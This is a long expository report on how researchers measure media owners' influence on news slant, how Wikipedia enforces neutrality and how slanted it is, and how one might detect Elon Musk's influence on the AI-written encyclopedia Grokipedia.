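Here, y is the newspaper's slant, "ideal" is the slant that would attract the most readers, and μ is the owner's own push to the left or right. For an owner who cares only about profit, ρ₀ and μ are zero and ρ₁ is 1. Gentzkow and Shapiro approximated the ideal slant using the local Republican vote. They let μ differ between owners but kept it the same for all of one owner's papers. They also allowed for differences between states, because regional vocabulary could otherwise be mistaken for an owner's influence. The method works only if some owners have papers in different places, and half of the chains in the sample operated in more than two states.

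Across 429 newspapers, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant within states, compared with 4% for owners. A typical difference between owners (one standard deviation) mattered about as much for slant as a 4-percentage-point difference in the local Republican vote. Slant was unrelated to political donations by newspaper companies and their executives.

If newspapers shaped their readers' politics, the 22% would partly reflect that influence. To check for this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from its church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to have affected much. The estimated effect of readers on slant hardly changed.

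The 4% is easy to over-interpret because most of the variation in the scores is noise. Dividing by the 37% that is not noise roughly corrects for this, and raises the owners' share to about 10% and the readers' share to about 60%. The original 4% also has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. At the top of the 95% confidence interval, owners would account for about a third of the real variation. Readers clearly matter more than owners in this sample, but the study doesn't show that owners have no effect.

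The owners' share is also an average over many owners. If most of them left their editors alone and one dictated the news, the share would still be small. Gentzkow and Shapiro add that owners may strongly influence coverage of particular subjects. They cite Gilens and Hertzman, who found that newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favorably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. An index covering a year of political news would barely reflect such a difference.

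### Sinclair's purchase of local television stations

When an outlet is sold, researchers can compare its coverage before and after the sale. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) does this for television stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. Sinclair, a large American chain with a conservative reputation, requires its stations to air segments it produces centrally. Many of these featured Boris Epshteyn, who had worked in Donald Trump's White House. On 1 September 2017, Sinclair completed its purchase of 14 stations from the Bonten Media Group. Ten of them, in seven local markets, produced their own news.

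Martin and McCrain used transcripts from June to December 2017, divided into two-and-a-half-minute segments. They scored the segments about national politics with a version of the phrase index, on the scale of DW-NOMINATE, a left-right score for members of Congress computed from roll call votes. Higher scores are further right.

The news itself was different in the autumn, so comparing the stations before and after the sale would not isolate the new owner's effect. Martin and McCrain used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. The untreated group was the other stations in the same markets. The table sets that group's score before the sale to zero and derives the rest from Martin and McCrain's estimates.

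| | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations that Sinclair bought | −0.009 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| Other stations in the same markets | 0 | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| Difference | −0.009 | +0.014 | +0.023 |

The estimated effect of the purchase is the first change minus the second:

0.002 − (−0.021) = 0.023.

The estimate of 0.023 is tiny on the scale of Congress, but it is about one standard deviation of local news stations' scores, which differ little from one another. The standard error is 0.009, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.005 to 0.041.

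The stations that Sinclair bought barely moved, and nearly all of the effect comes from their competitors moving left. To credit Sinclair with the whole 0.023, one has to assume that its new stations would otherwise have moved left by the same amount, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Martin and McCrain support it by showing that the two groups followed similar paths until the sale, but they had only three months of earlier transcripts, and the scores are noisy. If something unrelated to Sinclair pushed only the competitors to the left, the estimate would wrongly include that shift as Sinclair's influence.

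Viewer demand is a poor explanation for the result. After Sinclair bought them, the stations lost about 600 households per news program relative to their competitors, or 2.5% of a typical audience. The loss was not statistically significant, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700 households. So Sinclair doesn't seem to have found unmet local demand for conservative news, at least in the three months the data cover.

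Sinclair's motive is less clear. After the purchase, the share of news about national politics rose by three percentage points relative to competitors, and the share about local politics fell. National segments are cheap because every station in the chain can air them. Sinclair's new stations also increased coverage of Trump's scandals about as much as coverage of foreign policy, although a company that only wanted to help Trump would have had reason to avoid the scandals. Martin and McCrain conclude that saving money was at least part of the explanation. If that was the whole explanation, the purchase caused slant without owner-directed steering, because Sinclair did not choose the content for its politics. The segments Sinclair required its stations to air are better evidence of a political purpose than the change in the average score.

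In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) later examined whether other large chains do the same. They studied 216 station purchases: 63 by Sinclair, 78 by Nexstar and 75 by Gray. They measured local coverage, not slant, by counting mentions of local places and politicians. Local coverage fell by about 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar did, and did not change significantly under Gray. Averaging the three chains would have produced an effect close to zero, even though two of them changed the news substantially. A small average effect of ownership is therefore weak evidence of what a particular owner does.

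### Murdoch's purchase of the *Wall Street Journal*

*Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) studied a single sale, Rupert Murdoch's purchase of the *Wall Street Journal* from the Bancroft family in August 2007. Six coders recorded whether each front-page story and editorial published over 27 months dealt with politics. The *New York Times* served as the comparison.

Political stories rose from 29.86% to 47.14% of the *Journal*'s front page, and from 59.83% to 66.59% of the *Times*'s. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an effect of 10.5 percentage points. The *Journal*'s editorials, which were already mostly political, did not change significantly relative to the *Times*.

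Because 2008 was an election year, Archer and Clinton also measured the effect without stories about candidates and campaigns, and it was slightly larger, at 11.5 points. They also looked at three months of 2004, the previous presidential election year, when only 38.52% of the *Journal*'s front-page stories were political. Comparisons with *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*, based on one week per month, gave effects of 18 and 19 points, though the *Post* result was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the time of year.

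The financial crisis is harder to rule out. Credit markets froze in the same month as the purchase, and by late 2008 the American government was rescuing banks. The coders counted any story that mentioned public policy or a federal agency as political, so a business newspaper could have scored much higher under any owner. The other newspapers covered the crisis too, but it probably changed their front pages less.

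The study also measures how much the *Journal* wrote about politics, which is different from slant because the added coverage could lean left, right or neither way. Archer and Clinton are careful about this distinction and about Murdoch's motives. He may have liked political news, or he may have expected it to sell.

An owner can also influence a newspaper in ways that are hard to see in its text. Archer and Clinton describe research by Chomsky, who read the correspondence between Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, and its top editor, Turner Catledge. Between 1956 and 1962, Sulzberger sent Catledge 156 story suggestions. Catledge sometimes passed on Sulzberger's memos as his own, so the reporters who received them would not have known they were following the owner's wishes.

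### Italian television under Berlusconi

*Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) examines a change in control of Italy's public broadcaster that involved no sale. The ruling coalition largely controls Italian public television. In the 2001 election, power passed from the center-left to the center-right under Silvio Berlusconi, who also owned the main private television network. News on public television then shifted to the right.

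The timing fits political control, but the election also changed the news. Ministers get airtime because they govern, and after 2001 the ministers were on the right, so even a neutral broadcaster might have shown more right-wing politicians. Berlusconi's private network is a natural comparison because it covered the same government and had the same owner before and after the election. If public television shifted more than the private network did, that would be better evidence of political control than the shift alone. The comparison is imperfect because Berlusconi's network might also have changed once he was prime minister.

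### Why the findings differ

Two studies of newspapers suggest that owners have little influence on slant, but both rely on an imperfect measure of what the owner wants. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined three changes of ownership and found no clear movement toward the average slant of the buyer's other papers. Boxell and colleagues, using newer data, took the gap in slant between a newspaper and the buyer's other outlets in the year before the purchase and found no sign that it closed afterwards. Both studies use the average slant of the buyer's other outlets as a proxy for the slant the buyer wants. If a chain tailors each newspaper to its own town, that average reflects the towns' politics, and the buyer has no reason to move a new paper toward it. The results are therefore evidence against owners imposing one slant everywhere, but weaker evidence about the influence of an owner with a few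 strong opinions.

Studies that measure content more broadly do find effects. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) uses takeovers that fell through as a comparison group. Buyers had picked those outlets too, so any tendency to pick congenial outlets should affect both groups. When a deal failed, the gap in coverage between the outlet and its would-be buyer did not close, and the study concludes that acquisitions cause outlets to converge. Its measures don't show whether the convergence is political, since two outlets under one owner may simply publish the same articles.

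*Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) looks at pairs of news outlets that gained or lost a common owner. In one set of estimates, the seven ownership changes that each involved more than 100 pairs had an average effect of 0.227 on the similarity of the outlets' content, while the other 85 changes averaged 0.047. The owner with the most pairs accounted for 43% of them. Such a study can have many observations and still depend mostly on what a few companies did.

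The choice of owners probably explains much of the disagreement. Martin and McCrain studied a chain that already had a reputation for conservative news, while Gentzkow and Shapiro averaged over every newspaper owner they could find.

Slanting coverage toward an owner's politics may also drive away more of the audience in some media than in others. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated, though imprecisely, that a newspaper would lose about 18% of its circulation by moving one standard deviation away from the slant its readers want. The Sinclair stations moved by about one standard deviation relative to their competitors and lost perhaps 2.5% of their viewers. Many people watch local news for the weather, sports and crime, and they put up with the politics. An encyclopedia is probably more like the television stations, since most of its articles have nothing to do with politics. If so, Musk could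 slant the political articles without losing many readers.

### Substitutes for a change of owner

None of these designs applies directly to Grokipedia, because Musk has always controlled it. SpaceX's purchase of xAI changed the legal owner, but Musk controlled both companies.

Gentzkow and Shapiro could estimate μ in their formula for newspaper slant because it differed between owners. With a single owner, μ is the same for every article and can't be separated from the constant ρ₀, which also contains everything else that affects the whole site, such as Grok's training data. Grokipedia's 6 million articles don't help, because they all have the same owner. Researchers need another source of variation, such as times when the owner's influence changed, products that share only some of Grokipedia's features, or topics on which the owner's views would push the text in an unusual direction.

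**Changes between versions.** Researchers could compare Grokipedia articles from before and after the move to version 0.2, the mass rewrite or the restart after the freeze. A convincing study would need archived copies of the same articles from both periods, and a comparison group to account for shifts in the news. Wikipedia articles on the same subjects could serve as that group, if Wikipedia's editors were not also reacting to Grokipedia. Researchers would also need to know what xAI changed, which is harder. A new version may combine a new model, new sources and a new length limit, any of which could shift the average slant unintentionally. Ideally, xAI would change only the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user request.

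If Musk publicly criticizes an article and it then moves toward his view, while similar articles he did not mention stay the same, he is a plausible cause of the change. Researchers would have to list his complaints before looking at the articles. Otherwise, they might remember only the complaints that were followed by the changes he wanted. They would also need frequent, dated copies of the articles.

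The same pattern could have two other causes. A complaint from Musk may lead his followers to submit many edit suggestions, which Grok then accepts. Musk is also most likely to complain about unusually bad passages, which a later rewrite would probably make more ordinary anyway. Articles that other prominent people criticized but Musk ignored would make a good comparison group for checking both. The freeze allows an especially clear test, because a change made during it, within days of a complaint from Musk, would point to someone at xAI stepping in.

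Musk also controls the Grok chatbot and the social network X. If both lean the same way as the encyclopedia, their shared owner may not be the reason. Newspapers in one chain may lean the same way because they share a region, and the chatbot and the encyclopedia may agree because they share a model and its training data.

Varying one thing at a time would be more informative. Outside developers can use Grok with their own instructions, so one could have it write encyclopedia articles from the sources that Grokipedia cites. If Grokipedia's versions were consistently closer to Musk's views, the likely reason would be xAI's instructions or edits for the site. If both sets were equally slanted, the cause would be the model or the sources. xAI could still be responsible, because it also trains the model. The experiment would need the version of Grok that wrote Grokipedia's articles, which may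 no longer be available.

Topics on which Musk disagrees with his political side help isolate his influence. Training data, conservative sources and conservative readers would all tend to push an article toward the usual conservative position, while only Musk's influence should push it toward his own. In December 2024, for example, he defended visas for skilled foreign workers against criticism from many of Trump's supporters. His companies are also useful test topics, as the Telecommunications Act was for newspaper owners, because he has a large stake in how people see them and most readers have none.

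This design doesn't require a before-and-after comparison, but it depends heavily on the choice of topics. Researchers would have to choose more than two or three from Musk's recorded statements before reading Grokipedia. They would also have to show that his position on each topic differs from the common one in Grok's sources. Technology companies and the business press widely support visas for skilled workers, so an article that favors them could reflect that coverage rather than Musk's views. Asking other companies' models to write on the same topics from the same sources would help distinguish his influence from that of the sources.

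## How Wikipedia enforces neutrality and how slanted it is

Studies of Grokipedia nearly always use Wikipedia as the reference text, so their results depend on how neutral Wikipedia is. Wikipedia is also a useful contrast because volunteers write it, argue about it in public and leave a record of every change. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, rarely changes the content.

### The neutrality rule

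Wikipedia's central rule is *neutral point of view*, or NPOV. Articles must represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion, without taking sides. Editors cannot agree to set the rule aside, but they do have to agree on what it means for a particular article, and most of their disputes are about this.

The principle of *due weight* requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, however popular it is with the public or with other editors. Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger, suggested a rough test in 2003. It should be easy to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view that almost nobody holds does not belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true. Giving every opinion equal space would violate the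 rule, because it would make fringe beliefs look like serious rivals to established ones.

NPOV also covers attribution. Editors state uncontested facts directly, in what they call "Wikipedia's voice", but must attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to the people who hold them. Attributing an established fact is also a mistake, because a phrase like "some scientists believe" makes the fact look doubtful.

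A separate policy, *verifiability*, requires that readers be able to check each claim against a reliable published source, even if the editor is certain the claim is true. Quotations and disputed claims need a citation next to them, and editors should immediately remove contentious claims about living people that lack a good source.

All of this depends on which sources editors consider reliable. They keep a public list that rates sources they have repeatedly argued about, with links to the discussions behind each rating. The ratings run from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should normally not cite the source. A rating may cover only some subjects. In June 2024, for example, editors decided that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They still considered it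 roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved.

Editors can also blacklist a website, so that the software rejects links to it. They blacklisted the conservative Heritage Foundation's site in March 2025, after The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reported that Heritage planned to expose the identities of editors it considered antisemitic. They did this more to protect editors than because of Heritage's accuracy.

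The source list can tilt an article even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose eight newspapers cover a subject, four of them one point left of center and four one point right. An article that gives them all equal weight sits at zero. If editors then rule two of the right-leaning papers unreliable, the average of the remaining six is

(−4 + 2)/6 = −⅓,

and an equally careful article will sit a third of a point to the left. If the two papers often print false stories, the list has done its job. If they are as accurate as the other six, the list has introduced a bias, and it will affect every article on which editors would have used those papers. Nothing in the history of any one article would look wrong.

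### How editors settle disputes

Most disputes start when one editor changes an article and another undoes the change. If they can't agree, they can take the dispute further.

| Step | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and revert | Editors of the article | Each version, with its date, the account that made it and the exact changes |
| Talk page | Anyone who joins the discussion | Signed and dated comments |
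| Noticeboard | Editors who follow one kind of problem, such as doubtful sources | The same, but with people from outside the article |
| Request for comment | An uninvolved editor who closes the discussion | All the opinions, and usually written reasons for the result |
| Restrictions | Administrators | Logs of page locks and blocked accounts |
| Arbitration | A committee that editors elect | The findings, the votes and most of the evidence |

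Administrators normally block an editor who reverts a page more than three times within 24 hours. On articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict, the limit is one revert a day, and an editor needs an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits. The account requirement keeps out throwaway accounts, but the World Jewish Congress complains that it also keeps out many Israelis who know the subject well.

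A *request for comment* opens a dispute to the wider community, and each participant states a position and gives reasons. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Add Gaza Genocide to List of Genocides Article*, the editor who closes the discussion considers the numbers on each side and how well the arguments fit site policy. Although this is in theory not a vote, an editor quoted in Jewish Journal's *7 Tactics Wikipedia Editors Used to Spread Anti-Israel Bias Since Oct. 7* says that many would treat anything over two-thirds as consensus if the arguments were about equally strong. Cases are difficult when one side has the better policy argument and the other has more people.

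Many requests for comment never reach a decision. Im, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia*, collected 7,316 of them from a seven-year period and interviewed ten editors who often close them. Editors had formally closed about 58%, and roughly a third of all the requests had gone stale. When there is no consensus, the older text usually stays, which gives an advantage to whoever got their wording in first.

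Edit wars on Wikipedia aren't always settled on the merits. *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri et al., 2012) found that editors could often reach consensus in a reasonable time, even on controversial articles. The longer wars typically ended because outsiders stepped in, or because one side got tired or had more people.

The Arbitration Committee has the final say over editors' conduct, but it does not rule on content. In January 2025, it banned eight editors from the topic of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict for their behavior. Six were considered pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel. The committee also created a penalty that limits an editor to making at most a third of their edits on that conflict. A case like this can remove the most aggressive editors from a dispute without anyone deciding whether the articles they wrote are accurate.

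The historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued in 2023 that a group of editors of Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland had played down Polish involvement in the murder of Jews. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee opened a case and banned two editors from the subject, but it had no power to decide whether Grabowski and Klein were right about the history. Piotr Konieczny disputed their main conclusions in an academic journal in 2025.

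Administrators are also subject to review. JPxG (2024), a Wikipedia administrator, points to a public log of every formal action he has taken and to a noticeboard where other editors can challenge administrators' decisions. The committee often removes administrators for misconduct.

### The dispute over the "Gaza genocide" article

A draft written for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, traces the early history of one article that has been through most of these steps. An editor created the article on 29 December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Six days later, an administrator restricted editing to experienced editors.

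On 3 May 2024, editors began discussing three options for a new article title. Supporters of "Gaza genocide" argued that the sources showed a scholarly consensus, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024), and editors chose that title in July. They then held a request for comment on whether to add Gaza to Wikipedia's list of genocides. Opponents said that the accusation was too widely disputed to state in Wikipedia's voice, especially before the International Court of Justice had ruled. The editor who closed the discussion found a consensus for adding Gaza. Editors also rejected four other requests to rename the article.

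By late 2025, the article's first sentence described the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction" of the Palestinian people in Gaza, carried out by Israel. The sentence did not attribute this description to anyone, although the same paragraph then listed United Nations bodies, human rights groups and scholars who had reached that conclusion.

*A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes Wales's objections. When the journalist Walter Isaacson read him the sentence in a CNN interview in November 2025, Wales called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time. He had also posted a statement on its talk page on 2 November, writing that the claim of genocide was "highly contested", so stating it in Wikipedia's voice broke the neutrality rule. He proposed saying instead that governments, legal bodies and other organizations had either described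 Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

Most of the replies to Wales were hostile. One editor told him to show his homework and said he was "just an editor". Another pointed to the dozens of hours of discussion behind the current text. A third asked why Wikipedia should give the opinions of partisan commentators and governments the same weight as those of the UN and human rights scholars, and Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands".

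Both sides relied on the same policy. Wales invoked the part that forbids stating seriously contested claims as fact. His opponents invoked due weight, under which a claim isn't seriously contested merely because powerful people reject it. They disagreed about whose objections count. If the relevant sources are genocide scholars and human rights organizations, the article's supporters have a strong case. Wales looked to a wider group. In GZERO Media's *Wikipedia's cofounder says the site crossed a line on Gaza*, he noted that no major news organization used the word "genocide" in its own voice about Gaza, and said that taking a side should require near unanimity. The neutrality policy has no such threshold and no rule for weighing a legal scholar against a news agency or a government, so someone can read the whole discussion and still not know which version is more neutral.

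The public record is much clearer about who did what. An administrator locked the article on 28 October after other disputes, five days before Wales posted his statement. *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025) recounts that after the Scottish newspaper The National broke the story on 3 November, some news outlets wrongly reported that Wales had locked the article. Al Jazeera made this error in *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the 'Gaza genocide' page?* (2025) and later published a correction.

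In December, 43 organizations criticized Wales and Sanger for trying to censor the article. CAIR's *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025), a letter from a Muslim civil rights group to the Wikimedia Foundation's board and Wikipedia's editors, urged them to block the founders' interventions. In November 2026, the article still opened with essentially the same sentence.

This is close to the test proposed earlier for Musk, which was whether an article changes after the owner complains about it. Wales does not own Wikipedia, but he co-founded it, holds a seat on the Foundation's board and is its best-known spokesman. He complained on television and on the talk page but lost the dispute. This shows that the volunteers can refuse him, and anyone can verify that they did, though one case can't show that he never has influence. Wales used to have more power. According to the draft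 in The Signpost, he gave up his right to ban editors in 2022 and lost his administrator's powers in 2023.

### Measurements of Wikipedia's slant

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2012) applied Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index to 28,382 articles about American politics as they stood in January 2011. Older articles leaned toward the Democrats on average. Newer ones leaned less or toward the Republicans, which brought the overall average closer to neutral.

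One might expect that editors had gradually corrected the older articles, but most articles kept roughly the slant they started with. The average moved mainly because people wrote new articles with different slants. To see why this matters, suppose 100 old articles average two points left of center and 300 new ones average half a point right. The overall average is

(−200 + 150)/400 = −0.125,

which looks nearly neutral, even though someone who reads one of the old articles gets the same slanted text as before.

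In *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics with articles on the same subjects in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which paid experts wrote. Researchers now use this matched-pair design to study Grokipedia. Greenstein and Zhu measured both slant, which is how far an article leans and toward which party, and bias, which is the size of the lean regardless of party. Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats than *Britannica*'s and were more biased. The Democratic lean was strongest on subjects such as civil rights and corporations, while articles on immigration leaned Republican.

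Article length explains much of the gap in bias between Wikipedia and *Britannica*. About 73% of the Wikipedia articles contained at least one partisan phrase, compared with 34% of the *Britannica* articles, but Wikipedia's articles are much longer and so have more chances to include one. Per word, the two encyclopedias were about equally biased.

The difference also shrank in articles that editors had revised many times. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that articles keep their slant, since most articles get few revisions. It also doesn't prove that revision removes slant, because people most often revise articles on famous subjects, which may differ in other ways, such as having better sources.

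In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analyzed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics by comparing how much the editor contributed to articles on conservative and on liberal subjects, and a survey of editors suggested that this measure was related to party affiliation. Teams that included committed editors from both sides produced better articles than teams of moderates or teams that leaned one way. These mixed teams also had longer debates and cited Wikipedia's policies more often.

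This is encouraging for a system that relies on argument, but "better" here refers to Wikipedia's own quality ratings, which are based on thorough coverage and good citations as well as balance, so a slanted article can still score highly. The teams were also self-selected, and a subject that attracts committed people from both sides probably attracts more work in general.

Kalla and Aronow (2015) avoided that problem by running an experiment. For *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, they added positive and negative facts, all reliably sourced, to the Wikipedia biographies of US senators. Editors removed the negative facts more often and more quickly. The difference did not appear for senators who had recently retired or died, so it seems to come from people who protect sitting politicians of either party. If Grokipedia's biographies of current politicians are harsher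 than Wikipedia's, the reason may therefore be that Wikipedia's are too favorable.

The most cited recent evidence of a left-wing bias is *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado collected 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of politicians, journalists and organizations, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mentioned them. Passages about right-leaning figures were rated more negative on average than passages about left-leaning ones. Rozado described the difference as mild to moderate, and it did not appear for British members of Parliament or American think tanks.

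Sentiment is an imperfect measure of slant, because a difference between two groups of politicians could reflect what they did. If Wikipedia's editors disliked everyone on the right, its articles should describe British Conservatives more negatively than Labour members, but they apparently don't. That suggests a lean specific to certain people or to American politics, or a difference in the events themselves. Rozado's method can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to add the same kind of fact about politicians of both parties and see which additions editors keep, as Kalla and Aronow did for senators.

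Other results depend heavily on what researchers measure. *The Wisdom of the Crowd is not a Forgone Conclusion* (Krebs, Oeberst and von der Beck, 2023) compared articles on controversial subjects and found no significantly greater slant in Wikipedia than in *Britannica*. Both were more balanced than Conservapedia and RationalWiki, two openly ideological sites. Faris and colleagues (2017) rated websites by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them around the 2016 election. By this measure, Wikipedia was center-right, but that probably reflects who was posting links to Wikipedia more than the content of its articles.

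On this evidence, Wikipedia's coverage of American politics probably leans modestly to the left, with more slant in articles that few people have revised. But the Greenstein and Zhu results describe text from 2011 and 2012, and nobody has measured Wikipedia's distance from neutral in a way that would let us subtract it from the gap between Wikipedia and Grokipedia. If Grokipedia is slightly to the right of Wikipedia, the difference could therefore be a correction of Wikipedia's slant, but a large difference would be harder to explain that way.

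### The critics' case

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and has since started or joined several competitors. He argues that Wikipedia has abandoned the neutrality policy he helped to write, and that its articles now present an establishment view as fact. His examples include an article on drug legalization with little about the possible dangers of legalization, and a biography of Joe Biden that left out many Republican concerns. In September 2025, he proposed nine reforms, including allowing competing articles on the same subject, ending source blacklists and publicly identifying the site's most powerful editors.

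Academic research supports part of this account. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) found that Wikipedia's editors gradually came to interpret the neutrality rule more strictly against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Editors who disagreed kept losing arguments and many of them left, which made later arguments easier for the other side to win. Steinsson considers this the reason Wikipedia became more reliable, while Sanger sees a faction taking over. They largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether the people who left were wrong.

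Musk's criticism is less detailed. In December 2024, he urged people to stop donating to "Wokepedia" until it restored balance to its "editing authority". DiResta argues that the real fight is over who writes the rules about sources, and the example of the eight newspapers shows why both sides care so much. Sanger complains that Wikipedia avoids conservative outlets, but its editors have also deprecated left-wing ones such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. Neither fact settles whether the ratings are slanted, and a fair test would compare the ratings of left-wing and right-wing outlets with similar records of accuracy.

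Other critics allege organized manipulation. In a March 2025 report, the ADL claimed to have found a group of at least 30 editors who evaded Wikipedia's rules to slant its coverage against Israel. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about the report in May. In August, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee cited the report when they opened an investigation into bias on Wikipedia, as part of a wider inquiry into foreign and academic efforts to influence American opinion.

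Klein, whose research the ADL cited, replied that the ADL had misrepresented her findings and used a faulty method, though Grabowski, her co-author on the Holocaust study, disagreed with her criticism. The ADL also had a grievance against Wikipedia, whose editors had downgraded it as a source nine months earlier. That is a reason to check the ADL's claims carefully against the public edit histories, but not to dismiss them.

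Wikipedia's defenders usually argue that its editors have varied politics and that articles become more neutral as more people edit them. Research on heavily revised articles gives this some support, but that support doesn't extend to articles that hardly anyone edits. In 2006, Jimmy Wales guessed that Wikipedia's community was slightly more liberal than the American public because English speakers worldwide are, though he said he had no data. If he was right, an article could be left of center in the United States but close to the center elsewhere, and studies that measure slant by comparison with Congress would count it as slanted.

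Sanger's later experience is open to both readings. 404 Media reported that Wikipedia had banned him for "canvassing", which means recruiting people to a discussion to change its outcome. Someone who already believes that Wikipedia expels its critics will see the ban as confirmation, but in December 2024 the Arbitration Committee had already banned two pro-Palestinian editors indefinitely and restricted three others in a case about the same offense.

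### What the public record can detect

Wikipedia's dispute system helps people detect slant because it makes disagreements public. Someone who suspects a sentence is slanted can look up which account added it and when, what it replaced, which sources other editors removed, and what arguments they gave. In her interview with Wales for Lawfare (2025), DiResta similarly observed that many institutions keep such arguments out of public view.

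Wikipedia's harshest critics use these records all the time. Zlochin (2026), in *How Wikipedia Rewrote Zionism*, calculated that editors had replaced four-fifths of the article on Zionism since October 2023, and checked the new text against the historians it cites. He concluded that it misrepresents several of them, including Benny Morris. The amount of text replaced doesn't show bias, because a rewrite can improve an article. The comparison with the sources is better evidence, and other people can repeat it.

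The detector depends on someone objecting. Suppose that each person who disagrees with a slanted sentence has a 5% chance of noticing and challenging it. If d such people follow the article, the probability that at least one of them challenges it is

1 − 0.95ᵈ.

With 100 people following the article, half of whom would disagree with the sentence, this is 92%. It falls to 23% if only 5 followers would disagree, whether the article has 10 followers or 100. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows that a large audience doesn't help much if nearly everyone in it has the same politics.

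A slant that an article's editors share is the hardest problem for outsiders to see, because it causes no disputes on the talk page. A quiet talk page may mean that the article is fair, or that everyone who might have complained has left, as Steinsson found many dissenters did. Outsiders can find this kind of slant only by comparing the article with something else, such as its sources or another encyclopedia.

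Small Wikipedia communities can fail to enforce neutrality even when the evidence is public. From 2011 to 2020, far-right nationalists controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and used it to falsify history, including the crimes of the Ustaše, Croatia's fascist movement of the 1930s and 1940s. In 2013, it had 466 active editors, including 27 administrators. Croatian historians and the education minister warned people about it that year. Anyone could read the edit histories throughout, but the people with the power to act on them were involved in the falsification, and Wikipedia did not ban the group until 2021.

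Organized groups can also hide their coordination while making their edits in public. In 2008, The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian publication, published leaked emails from a pro-Israel group, the Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting in America. The emails described a plan for sympathetic editors to pose as people interested in other subjects until they became administrators. In 2024, Jewish Insider reported that members of a pro-Palestinian group, Tech for Palestine, were coordinating edits on Discord, a chat service. Both plans came to light through messages written outside Wikipedia. Once the editors were known, their edit histories helped show how much they had done. The Tech for Palestine editors had made an estimated 260 edits to 114 articles. With so few edits per article, a reader of any one article would have had little chance of spotting a campaign.

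Much of this evidence would not exist if one company's model wrote and reviewed every article. No editors with different politics can revert Grok's edits, and having Grok check its own work adds nothing to d in the formula. Readers with other views can still object, but Grok decides whether to accept their changes. No uninvolved editor closes disputes, and no elected committee hears appeals.

An AI-written encyclopedia avoids some of Wikipedia's weaknesses. The model doesn't get tired of an argument, and a small group can't take over by becoming administrators. A company could also publish its prompts, its rules about sources and a full history of each article, which would let outsiders see when the instructions changed. But publication alone would not give anyone the power to refuse the owner, which Wikipedia's editors had when they refused Wales.

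Wikipedia's article histories show the date of each rewrite, the account responsible and the old text. Grokipedia lacked such records, so outsiders could only infer that xAI had rewritten it in March 2026.

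## Comparing matched articles and their sources

Outsiders cannot look up who changed a Grokipedia article and why, so most researchers study the finished text. They pair each article with the Wikipedia article of the same title, measure how much Grok changed the text, and rate the sources that each version cites. This comparison can show where Grok departed from Wikipedia and whether Grokipedia's sources lean further left or right than Wikipedia's.

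### Measuring how far a text has moved

Counting shared words works badly here, because a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word. Researchers therefore use *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two passages, one treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

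similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line of the formula is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, compared with 1 for identical passages.

Law's unrelated pairs of encyclopedia pages had an average similarity of about 0.62, so the realistic minimum is well above zero, and a drop from 0.90 to 0.77 is larger than it looks. A similarity of 0.90 also doesn't mean that 90% of the words match.

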